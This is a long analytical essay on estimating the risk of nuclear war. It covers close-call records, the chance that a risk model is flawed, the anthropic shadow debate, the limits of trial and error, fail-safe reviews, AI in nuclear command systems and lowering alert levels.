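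Even a complete series can be hard to interpret. The number of conferences NORAD called to examine a possible missile rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Over the same period, there were either none or two of the more serious Threat Assessment Conferences a year, with no clear trend. The rise would be bad news if it meant that the sensors were producing more errors, but it might only mean that there were more sensors or that officers had become quicker to call a conference after the embarrassments of 1979 and 1980.

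The evidence on whether close calls have become rarer is better for some kinds than for others. Crashes of aircraft carrying nuclear weapons almost certainly have, since the United States ended its routine flights with such weapons on board and a crash would be hard to hide. Confrontations between Washington and Moscow also became rarer after 1991, at least until the war in Ukraine, though India and Pakistan have had several crises since then. Nobody outside the governments concerned can say whether false alarms have become rarer. Bennett hopes that more complete lists of close calls will help to establish a lower bound on the risk of nuclear war, but that would also require knowing the probability that a close call escalates to war.

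A fall in the number of close calls also wouldn't be enough to show that the risk had fallen, because the chance of each one escalating may have changed. Lundgren estimates that the Cuban crisis had a 14 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. He puts the chance at 37 percent for the same crisis after 1976, when he thinks both sides were under pressure to launch on warning. On those figures, the yearly risk would rise even if crises became half as common.

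### A changing world

The risk of nuclear war clearly varies from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk between 1955 and 2021. He still assumes a constant risk when he estimates future risk, because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

Survival is evidence only about the total risk over the period, not how it was spread. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was one in three in October 1962 and zero in every other month since 1945. The chance of getting through all 81 years would have been 67 percent, the same as with a steady risk of 0.5 percent a year. With the steady risk, the chance of war in 2027 would be 0.5 percent, but with the concentrated risk it would depend entirely on whether there is another Cuban crisis.

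One response is to count only the years that resemble the present, but that leaves less evidence. Hellman starts in 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals, which gives 71 years by late 2026 and raises the upper bound from 3.6 to 4.1 percent. Barrett and colleagues start in about 1975, when they think the current warning systems and launch procedures came into use, which gives 51 years and a bound of 5.7 percent. Counting only the months since New START expired in February 2026 would leave almost no evidence.

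Some observers think the danger has risen sharply. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) wrote that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now pulling the trigger once for every year of the war. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk would have risen from about 1 percent to 17 percent. The chance of surviving four years at the higher rate would still be 48 percent, so four years of war without nuclear use would be only mild evidence against that rate. Hellman's comparison expresses a judgement about the war that survival can neither confirm nor rule out.

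The same is true of the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets each year to show how close its board thinks humanity is to catastrophe. Its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The board cited growing aggression among the major powers and the collapse of agreements between them. But the clock also covers climate change, biotechnology and artificial intelligence, and its seconds can't be converted into a probability.

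The National Academies committee would not say whether the overall risk was rising or falling, but it concluded that the uncertainty had grown because new technologies had spread widely and several nuclear powers were now competing instead of two. That weakens any estimate based on the Cold War, high or low.

### When the model itself is wrong

Each of these calculations gives a probability on the assumption that the model behind it is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that we should also allow for the chance that it isn't. The full probability of a disaster has two parts:

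P(disaster) = P(disaster if the model is sound) × P(the model is sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(it is flawed)

The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in March 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers understood the physics well enough, but they could not have learned from their calculations that a reaction was missing.

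The second part of the formula matters most when a model gives a very low risk. Imagine a detailed study that puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.001 percent a year. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that the study is badly wrong, and that without it we would fall back on a figure of 1 percent, roughly what Laplace's rule gives. Then

0.9 × 0.001% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.1% a year

The result is a hundred times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the study is wrong. If the study had found a risk of 2 percent, the same correction would have lowered it only to 1.9 percent.

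This makes it very hard to show by calculation that the risk is tiny, because we would have to be almost certain that the calculation had left nothing out. The true risk could still be low. A flawed model can exaggerate the danger as easily as understate it, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that several of their own inputs were too high. The fallback figure of 1 percent is also no more reliable than the thin record it came from.

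We can be fairly sure that Barrett and colleagues' fault tree leaves out some of the ways a nuclear war could start. The National Academies committee identified seven classes of scenario, including deliberate attacks, accidents, unauthorised launches and wars that a third party provokes, and said there could be others. Barrett and colleagues mainly modelled one class, wars that begin with false information, and within it they considered only mistaken signs of a missile attack. A government that used their tree to find and repair every fault in its warning system would lower the estimated risk, but nothing in the tree would have led it to check, for example, whether an analyst had used a chatbot to identify a Chinese ship's cargo.

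## Does our survival hide the true risk?

The estimates from eighty-one years without a nuclear war treat each year like a coin toss. Unlike a coin toss, a nuclear war could kill everyone who would record the result. Some philosophers think this matters, because people can only look back on a history in which somebody survived. If they are right, even the upper bound of 3.6 percent a year on the risk of nuclear war may be too low.

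### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating those who survived a danger as typical of everyone who faced it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is hardly evidence that the diet protects the heart, because no living centenarian can have had a fatal heart attack, whatever their diet.

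Now suppose the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to a hundred. That would be good evidence for the diet, even if they were the same ten people. How strongly their survival supports the diet depends on how the researcher found them.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that however common extinction-level catastrophes are, we will never find one in our own past, because nobody would have survived to look for it. The anthropic shadow is the part of possible history that nobody could observe for this reason. They concluded that past frequencies make such events look rarer than they are.

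Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 possible histories, each a million years long. The volcano erupts in 500 of them, and people survive the eruption in 50. People also survive in the 500 histories without an eruption. That makes 550 histories with anyone left to study the rocks, and only 50 of those contain an eruption. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving one, then

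share of surviving histories with an eruption = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

The true chance is 5.5 times higher than survivors would estimate from their history. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier, and if an eruption were deadly enough to kill everyone, no survivor would ever find one in their past. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for such events.

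Ćirković and colleagues applied this reasoning to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that colliders were safe because the Earth and Moon had survived about 4.5 billion years of more violent collisions caused by cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this was no reassurance, since no one could have observed anything else.

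### Thomas's reply

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The 9 percent is how often survivors would find an eruption if the true chance were 50 percent. A geologist must do the reverse and work out the chance from what is in the rocks.

Suppose the geologist thinks the chance of an eruption is either 50 or 10 percent and considers the two equally likely. Imagine 1,000 histories of each kind, with people again surviving one eruption in ten:

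| | Chance of eruption 50% | Chance of eruption 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 histories | 900 histories |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody survives | 450 | 90 |

If the geologist finds an eruption, the odds that the chance is 50 percent are 50 to 10, or five to one. If eruptions were harmless, the odds would be 500 to 100, also five to one. If the geologist finds no eruption, the odds are 500 to 900 whether or not eruptions are deadly. Deadliness makes no difference because it removes the same proportion of eruption cases from each column.

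Thomas explains this as two effects that cancel out. People survive in 910 of the histories with a low chance of eruption and only 550 of those with a high chance, so survival alone favours the low chance. But among survivors, finding an eruption favours the high chance by about eight to one, rather than the usual five to one. Together, the two effects give five to one again. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues overlooked the evidence from survival itself. This is base-rate neglect, like judging a medical test result without asking how common the disease is.

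The same reasoning applies to events that nobody could survive. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that heads is very unlikely. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be a little too low, whether or not heads is deadly.

All this treats the geologist's own survival as an ordinary fact. To defend that, Thomas moves from a coin to a volcano in small steps:

1. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads.
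2. Jacob now has a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. This time it never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence tells him nothing more about the coin.
3. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies eruptions on Earth. Each could have killed everyone there, but none did. She can reason about eruptions as Jacob reasons about heads.
4. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything that Jill knows about its history. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, and he could not. But they have the same evidence about volcanoes, so they should make the same estimate.

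The last two steps need assumptions about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when you are. To get from Jacob's dog to Jill, Thomas assumes we should trust known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Some philosophers instead start from an imaginary state in which you know you exist but not who you are. If you trust the chances in that state, finding out who you are favours worlds with fewer people, since you are more likely to be a given person among ten than among a hundred. This leads towards the doomsday argument that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. Thomas prefers to trust the chances in normal situations and accept whatever follows for the imaginary one, but admits that this is controversial.

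To extend the conclusion about Jill to Jack, Thomas assumes that, given everything that Jack and Jill both know, "I am Jack" is no more likely if eruptions are rare than if they are common. They both know that they both exist, but not which of the two they are, so it seems natural to give each possibility the same probability. Some philosophers would let Jack start with different probabilities, but Thomas points out that this gives him no special reason to worry more than Jill.

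### Our existence is evidence too

Writers on internet forums have made a shorter version of this argument about the Cold War. Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, asked seven people whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five gave what he considers the wrong answer. According to Bayes' theorem,

P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival)

We were more likely to survive the Cold War if it was safe than if it was dangerous, so learning that we survived makes it more probable that it was safe. Armstrong thinks people confuse this with the fact that anyone discussing the question must have survived, however dangerous the Cold War was.

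The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed their own death, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen had not been trying to hit their target.

Taylor, in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, and that both were equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving was then either 1 or 90 percent, so given that we survived, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. Taylor gets this result under both of the best-known rules for self-locating evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random person in whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption, you also start by treating worlds with more people as more likely to be real. The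 two rules often disagree, but they agree here because every history that includes people after the Cold War has the same total population.

### What can defenders of the shadow still say?

Defenders need some other rule. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, started a long discussion of what that rule could be. Trammell, a commenter, described one that would work. You first pick a moment in time at random, then pick among the worlds that still have people at that moment, without changing how likely you thought each kind of world was. People alive after the Cold War would then learn nothing from having survived that long. But Trammell didn't think anyone endorsed this rule, and under it Leslie's prisoner would also learn nothing about the marksmen.

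A better defence relies on the size of the universe. If there are enough planets like ours, some will have survivors even if the danger is enormous, so it is no surprise that somebody survived. What we can learn from our own survival then depends on our reference class, the group of people we think of ourselves as randomly drawn from. If it includes only people whose planets have lasted as long as ours, the shadow returns, because everyone in the group has survived however great the danger was.

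Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, tried this with two planets that faced either a 50 percent or a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, with both risk levels equally likely at the start. With an ordinary reference class, survivors should give the higher risk a probability of 39 percent under the self-sampling assumption and 36 percent under the self-indication assumption. A full anthropic shadow would have kept it at 50 percent. Trammell attributed the small gap between the two rules to the doomsday argument. A third commenter objected that survivors would make overconfident bets, but he simulated the game, found that ordinary reasoning gave the best results, and withdrew the objection.

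Thomas and the forum writers have the stronger argument, because the rules needed to defend the anthropic shadow have stranger consequences than the rules they replace. But philosophers still disagree about how to treat self-locating evidence, so we should still ask how much the shadow would change estimates of the risk of nuclear war if its defenders were right.

### Nuclear war would leave witnesses

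Ćirković and colleagues include global nuclear war among the risks that could end humanity, but they focus on natural disasters and say that we can generally learn little about man-made ones from deep history. Kaufman (2013), in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, points out that the shadow would apply in full only if a nuclear war would have killed everyone. Otherwise its strength depends on how many people would be alive today if there had been a war, compared with how many are alive now. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, which defends the shadow, reports that estimates of the death toll from an all-out war are around 70 percent of humanity.

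The remaining 30 percent would know about the war. So even if we adopt the rule most favourable to the shadow, and ask only how common a past like ours would be among people alive today, we still learn something from not finding a war in it. If S is the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war and r is the share of people left after one, then

share of people today with no nuclear war in their past = S / (S + (1 − S) × r)

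With a risk of 3 percent a year, S is about 8.5 percent. If a war would leave 30 percent of people alive, the share is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.3), or about 24 percent. The table compares this risk with one of 0.1 percent a year:

| Share of people lost in a war | People with no war in their past, at 3% a year | The same, at 0.1% a year | How strongly our record favours 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
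| None | 8% | 92% | 11 to 1 |
| 30% | 12% | 94% | 8 to 1 |
| 70% | 24% | 98% | 4 to 1 |
| 95% | 65% | 99.6% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Thomas's view gives 11 to 1 in every row. Defenders of the shadow get different answers, but with 70 percent of people lost, the years without a war still favour the lower risk by 4 to 1. This probably exaggerates the shadow, because it assumes that the population never recovers, whereas the survivors of a war in 1962 would have had more than sixty years to rebuild. A defender could reply that we should count only people who study questions like this one, many of whom live in the cities that a war would destroy. That might move us to the row for 95 percent, but people outside that group, such as farmers in Argentina, would know about the war just as well.

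*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* mocks the idea that our survival hides the true risk by applying it to King George VI's siblings. Nobody who knows he had five could exist in a world where he had six, but no one would say that is why he had five. Commenters replied that a nuclear war would have changed how many people are around to ask, whereas another royal baby would not. That is a fair answer to the joke, but the post also asks why we find two world wars in our past if setbacks to civilisation are so hard to observe. Those wars killed tens of millions of people, but most of humanity survived to remember them.

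### Near misses as a test

Close calls might let us check for a hidden risk without settling the philosophical question. If the risk had been high and we had been lucky, we would expect many close calls in our past and few or no wars.

*We live in the luckiest timeline* lists 42 nuclear close calls and interprets them as evidence of survivorship bias. If each had a one-in-four chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all 42 would have been about one in 180,000. A commenter objected that none of these events would have ended humanity, and that they are therefore not evidence of survivorship bias.

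A simpler problem is that we would expect the same pattern if the risk were low. If each close call had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in war, we would have had a 96 percent chance of getting through 42 of them without one. Anyone who put the chance at one in four each time should suspect that the figure was much too high, unless there was very good evidence for it.

A hidden risk needn't even produce a long list of close calls. Suppose close calls happen at random, once every two years on average, and each has an even chance of killing everyone. Survivors will find only the harmless ones, about one every four years. They would find the same number if close calls happened half as often and were never deadly.

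It is more useful to look at how far each incident went. Suppose a false alarm has to get past an officer, a commander and a national leader to start a war. If each of them stops nine in ten of the alarms that reach them, then out of 1,000 alarms the officer will stop 900, the commander 90 and the leader 9, and one will lead to war. If each stops only half, they will stop 500, 250 and 125, and the other 125 will lead to war. Survivors can see only the alarms that were stopped. About one in seven of those will have reached the leader if each person stops half, compared with one in 111 if each stops nine in ten.

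By this test, American false alarms in calm times look fairly reassuring. In 1979 officers held more than 1,500 routine conferences about sensor signals but at most two Threat Assessment Conferences, which is the steep fall that strong barriers should produce. The record of weapons accidents is also reassuring, because none of the more than thirty serious American accidents has caused a nuclear explosion. Our survival does not hide such explosions, since nearly everyone in the world would have lived to hear about it if a hydrogen bomb had exploded in North Carolina in 1961.

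Our survival also cannot hide small nuclear wars, because almost everyone would live through them. Suppose one nuclear war in three would end after a few explosions. If the total risk of nuclear war were 10 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without a small one would be only about 6 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would be 44 percent. So the absence of even a small nuclear war is evidence against a very high hidden risk, but not against a moderate one. Someone who thinks that almost any use of nuclear weapons would lead to all-out war would reject the one-in-three figure and learn less from this absence. Even then, as Michael Vassar pointed out to Taylor, people would probably rebuild after an all-out war, so if such wars were common, we should expect to find the remains of one.

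The test works least well for crises, where the danger was probably greatest. There have been few of them, and historians disagree about how many barriers were left. The incident aboard the submarine B-59 is the sort a hidden high risk would produce if the crew needed only one more officer's consent to fire its torpedo, but not if the captain was only shouting.

Ćirković and colleagues suggest avoiding the shadow for natural disasters by using evidence that doesn't depend on the Earth having survived. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the stars around us. Engineers can do something similar for nuclear accidents by testing a bomb's safety switch in a laboratory, where a failure harms nobody. The nearest equivalent for a crisis is a war game, which is a much weaker guide.

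## If failure cannot be survived, what can replace trial and error?

Engineers can learn about a bomb's safety switch by trial and error in a laboratory, but nobody can learn about nuclear war that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), extended this argument to all dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People learned from repeated experience to cope with wild animals, car crashes, epidemics and even world wars. With an existential risk, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

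Trial and error corrects a mistake only after somebody has made it, so however well it works on small mistakes, it cannot protect anyone from the first one that is too big to bear. This holds even if nuclear war is unlikely and governments are careful. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated dangerous civilian technologies, gives two conditions for trial and error to work well: the effects of a mistake must be bearable, and clear information about it must arrive fairly soon.

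### Three versions of the objection

People who call nuclear war a one-shot risk can mean different things:

- **Extinction:** nobody would be left to learn.
- **Price:** survivors could learn, but no lesson would be worth what it cost.
- **Novelty:** people would survive and learn, but the next failure would be different, so the lesson would not prevent it.

The extinction version fits only the largest wars, and perhaps not even those. Bostrom counts an all-out war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk because we can't rule out that it would wipe out humanity, directly or by destroying civilisation. He does not count a war between India and Pakistan. In 2022 a team of climate and food researchers estimated that famine could kill more than five billion people after an American–Russian war and more than two billion after an Indian–Pakistani one. Billions of people would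 survive even on these estimates, and modellers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had calculated in 2018 that a war in South Asia would cool the climate much less than researchers assume in such estimates.

The objection that a failure would do too much harm to justify the lesson covers far more cases than the objection that no one would survive to learn from it. It applies to a full nuclear exchange whether or not anyone survives, and to a war that destroys a few cities. People can learn from nuclear explosions, since much of the later reluctance to use the weapons came from Hiroshima, but no one would propose destroying another city to reinforce that lesson.

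Even a failure we survive may teach us little about new kinds of failure. If the Goldsboro bomb had exploded in 1961, engineers would have redesigned its safety devices, but they would have learned nothing about how submarine captains act under depth charge attack.

| Event | Would anyone be left to learn? | Would the price be bearable? | Would the lesson help next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon explodes by accident | Yes | For the country, probably. For the people nearby, no. | Often. Engineers could look for the same fault in other weapons. |
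| A state uses one or a few weapons in a war | Yes | No, though most institutions would survive | Partly. Other leaders might become more cautious, or might conclude that nuclear use works. |
| India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war | Yes | No | Partly. Their leaders and forces differ from those of other nuclear states. |
| The United States and Russia fight an all-out war | Probably | No | Hardly. Few of the institutions that could use the lesson would remain. |

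For nuclear war, then, the objection rests mostly on how much harm a failure would do, which makes it less sweeping than Bostrom's version. A failure of the whole system would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn, but people can learn from failures of its parts if the harm is small enough.

### Testing the parts

The parts of a nuclear force often fail. Chips break, the moon sets off radar warnings of a missile attack, and technicians drop sockets. Engineers can also make parts fail on purpose. Morone and Woodhouse think regulators facing a possible catastrophe should first limit the damage a mistake could do, then proceed by trial and error within those limits.

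Their best example is research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another. In the 1970s many people feared that an altered microbe would escape and start an epidemic. Regulators banned the riskiest experiments and required containment for others, while scientists tested some of the worst cases. As the tests came back negative, regulators relaxed the rules.

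Nuclear reactors were harder to test. In the early 1950s engineers let the water boil in small experimental reactors, which many had feared would make them unstable. The reactors stayed stable, and the industry went on to build reactors that work this way. In July 1985 researchers in Idaho cut off the coolant to a small reactor to find out what it would release. But Morone and Woodhouse doubt that melting down a full-size reactor would be worth the danger, even in a remote place. A meltdown can take many courses, and each test would show only one.

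Nuclear war has the same problem on a larger scale. NORAD's warning system in the early 1980s had 84 computers. Testing each one alone would have taken 84 tests, testing every pair 3,486, and testing every group of three 95,284. These counts leave out the radars, the software and the people. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on safety analysis, uses "unexampled" for rare, unlucky combinations of events that cause accidents in thoroughly tested and analysed systems.

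Tests in calm conditions can also mislead us about a crisis. Suppose a false alarm has to fool three people before it can start a war, and drills show that each of them is fooled one time in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, one alarm in a million will fool all three. But suppose fear and exhaustion in a crisis raise each person's error rate to one in five. One alarm in 125 would then fool all three. Even if crises made up only 1 percent of the time, about one alarm in 12,000 would fool all three overall, roughly eighty times the rate the drills suggested.

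### Wildavsky's defence of mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that seeking safety in advance could be dangerous. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, he wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to defend his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people can't try anything new if they must first guarantee that nothing will go wrong, a test the steam engine would never have passed.

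Wildavsky's argument is about safety as well as progress. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and people make later ones safer by correcting the faults that show up in use. With fewer trials, more faults stay hidden. We can also imagine far more disasters than will happen. A society that tries to prevent them all will use up the money and attention it needs to deal with the one it didn't imagine. Wildavsky called prevention "anticipation" and the ability to recover "resilience", and wanted a balance between them.

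Aaron Wildavsky developed the case in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. In a review, Martin Katzman agreed that societies which took economic risks had become richer, and that richer societies had become much healthier. But he pointed out that extra wealth doesn't always lengthen lives, since people in Utah lived longer than those in richer Nevada. Katzman also conceded that pessimists could say it was too early to judge the outcome with nuclear weapons.

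Wildavsky was writing about nuclear power, where the record supports his argument. According to Morone and Woodhouse, people living within fifty miles of Three Mile Island received on average less than 1 percent of the radiation they would get from natural sources in a year. The industry survived the accident and learned from it. In his letter, Wildavsky compared refusing risk to a parody of a gangster film in which a crook hears that "your first mistake will be your last". That warning would be close to literally true of a full nuclear exchange.

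His own rule allows for this. He would guard in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and leave the rest to resilience, and nuclear war is surely among the most dangerous. His argument is more useful as a warning about the remedies. Disarmament would be a trial nobody has run before, and so would keeping thousands of weapons for another century.

Resilience has a place in nuclear policy too. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) compared resilience with risk analysis for such threats and found the two about equally suitable. Food reserves could keep people alive after a nuclear war, and communications that survived the first explosions might let leaders end the war before more weapons were used. These measures would make more of the possible forms of nuclear war survivable, though still not acceptable.

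### Searching for failures before they happen

Some methods can find faults without a close call. Engineers at Bell Laboratories invented the fault tree in the early 1960s to look for ways an American Minuteman missile could launch by mistake. Because the analyst works backwards from the disaster, the method can expose a combination of failures that has never occurred, such as the loss of two supposedly independent safeguards that share a power supply.

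A fault tree contains only the failures that the analyst thought of, and it is poor at representing how frightened people behave. Morone and Woodhouse consider such analysis good for finding weak links but poor for measuring how safe a whole system is. The enormous range of results for nuclear war is consistent with their view. The essay on unexampled events emphasizes doing the analysis, several times, rather than the numbers it produces.

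Exercises are better at exposing bad plans. In June 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part in a war game called Proud Prophet. The political scientist Paul Bracken, who was involved, later wrote that the American side tried limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet side back down. The Soviet side retaliated, and the game ended in a full-scale war with half a billion dead in the first exchanges. Bracken says this simulated disaster put senior officials off several ideas about limited nuclear war.

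Pilots and air traffic controllers practise emergencies in simulators for the same reason. Morone and Woodhouse thought it might be unrealistic to expect a president to do this, but suggested that the president's immediate subordinates should. But those playing the enemy in a war game can only guess what the enemy would do. Normal accident theorists also argue, according to Sagan's comparison of theories, which Borrie reproduces, that organisations cannot train for operations that are unimagined, highly dangerous or politically unpalatable. An exercise can also alarm the other side, as Able Archer did five months after Proud Prophet.

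### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent inspection of a country's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, done to find ways that accident, error or an unauthorised person could cause their use. The best-known example is the American review of the early 1990s. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes what the public can learn about that review.

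Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, set up the committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Cold War was ending, and the committee thought that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. No single close call prompted its creation. It had to judge whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and also carry out a genuine order quickly. It heard from experts outside government, used "red teams" to challenge its work, and took account of dissenting views.

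Its clearest result was the decision to put coded locks on the submarines that carry long-range missiles, without waiting for a rogue crew to demonstrate the need. The Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997, more than thirty years after Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe.

The committee's staff also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Test missiles carry similar devices in case they veer off course. On a nuclear missile, such a device might let a government undo a mistaken launch, which is otherwise impossible. But an enemy who learned the signal could destroy the missiles in a real war. NTI found little public information about what the committee recommended on these devices, or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

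Large parts of the report remain classified, which is a serious weakness because outsiders cannot check which faults the Pentagon fixed. A review also covers only one country's forces. American inspectors could not have found the Soviet satellite fault that Petrov faced, or told Moscow how its own commanders would react to an American exercise.

Congress ordered another independent review in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, and the Biden administration announced in October 2022 that it would commission one. NTI says the review covers the weapons, the command network and the systems that warn of an attack, and argues that cyber threats had made it urgent. The announcement came thirty years after Kirkpatrick's report, a long gap given how quickly computer networks change.

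### Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

In September 2026 NTI called for a new round of fail-safe reviews, this time in every nuclear state and covering AI. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement is central to decisions. With AI, all three assumptions may be wrong. The people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

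Public debate has concentrated on whether a machine should be able to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that any government is unlikely to allow this, and that the greater concern is that AI will encourage an arms race, cause miscalculations and speed up events until people make worse decisions. NTI also thinks that keeping a "human in the loop" is insufficient. AI is entering through intelligence analysis, targeting and advice to commanders, and an official with a few minutes to decide may have no way to check its output. When the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026, people were in charge at every stage but were relying on a chatbot's mistake.

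AI could also prevent some false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of real ones. Programs could also detect when a sensor is producing strange data, and one of these might well have caught NORAD's faulty chip in 1980.

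But a program trained on thousands of tests and satellite launches still has no example of a nuclear missile attack to learn from, and neither do people. Agahi notes that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether one is a threat. Officers used that kind of context to dismiss the moonrise alarm of 1960.

Agahi illustrates the danger with an example from conventional war. In 2026 the American military used AI to identify targets in Iran, which greatly shortened the process. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when commanders don't adequately verify the intelligence behind such targeting assessments. The time AI saves improves safety only if people use some of it to check that intelligence.

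### More time, lower alert, fewer hazards

A government can also make mistakes less dangerous without knowing what they will be. For example, it can give leaders longer to decide by planning to retaliate after an attack instead of during it, or by relying more on submarines that an enemy can't easily find. In 1979 and 1980 officers determined within minutes that warnings of an attack were false, and a president with hours to decide would have little reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. The extra time wouldn't prevent a weapon from exploding by accident or stop a leader who wants a war.

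Governments can also lower the alert level of their weapons so that crews physically cannot launch them at once, either by storing warheads apart from missiles or by locking open the switches that ignite the engines. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. By contrast, the American and Russian promise of 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other changed very little, because crews could restore the targets almost immediately.

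In normal accident theory's terms, lower alert loosens a tightly coupled system. Borrie quotes Bruce Blair's finding that steps that make a quick, deliberate launch easier compete with those that prevent a mistaken one, especially in a crisis. Lower alert is also hardest to maintain in a crisis. If one side starts putting warheads back on its missiles, the other may see preparations for an attack and hurry to do the same. Removing and returning warheads also requires more handling, which creates chances for accidents.

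The most reliable method is to remove the hazard. In the autumn of 1991 Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take short-range nuclear weapons off their surface ships and attack submarines. Until then, preventing another incident like the one on the B-59 depended on training, rules and the good sense of officers like Arkhipov. A crew without a nuclear torpedo cannot fire one, however frightened the captain is. Removing the weapons also protects against mistakes that nobody has imagined. But neither side could inspect the other's ships, and either government could put the weapons back.

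### Does risk reduction breed overconfidence?

Governments and researchers often call these measures "nuclear risk reduction". The idea appeals to people who think disarmament is out of reach, since even rivals have an interest in avoiding an accidental war. Pelopidas and Egeland (2024), in *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction*, reject it as a guiding idea. In their own summary on OUPblog, *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, they clarify that they don't oppose hotlines, electronic locks or changes of doctrine, some of which may reduce the danger.

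Pelopidas and Egeland object to basing policy on risk analysis, because it needs knowledge that nobody has in a secretive field where a single error could be disastrous. It also encourages officials to think they can manage nuclear weapons, and Pelopidas and Egeland argue that leading advocates of risk reduction have put too much faith in leaders' ability to stay in control. Because nobody can measure the risk, anyone can claim to be reducing it. People have used risk reduction to argue for deep cuts, new nuclear weapons and a return to nuclear testing.

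Supporters accept much of this. IAI (2020), a paper from an Italian institute of international affairs, says that the gaps in our knowledge of nuclear systems are likely to grow but must not prevent efforts to reduce the danger. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that risk reduction and abolition are steps on the same path. Pelopidas and Egeland could agree with most of the steps, but they fear that governments will take only the easy ones.

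NORAD's history gives some support to the charge of overconfidence. After the false alarm of 1979, officials promised that it could not happen again, and events soon proved them wrong. They should have stopped making such promises, but dropping the new rules would have been a mistake, because those rules made later errors less dangerous.

The complaint about vagueness applies more strongly to the slogan than to particular measures. We don't need to know the probability of nuclear war to see that a submarine without nuclear torpedoes is safer than one with them. When a measure reduces one danger but increases another, we have to compare the risks somehow. The "general ethic of restraint" that Pelopidas and Egeland suggest would not settle such cases, because a government could describe a new, smaller bomb as restraint.

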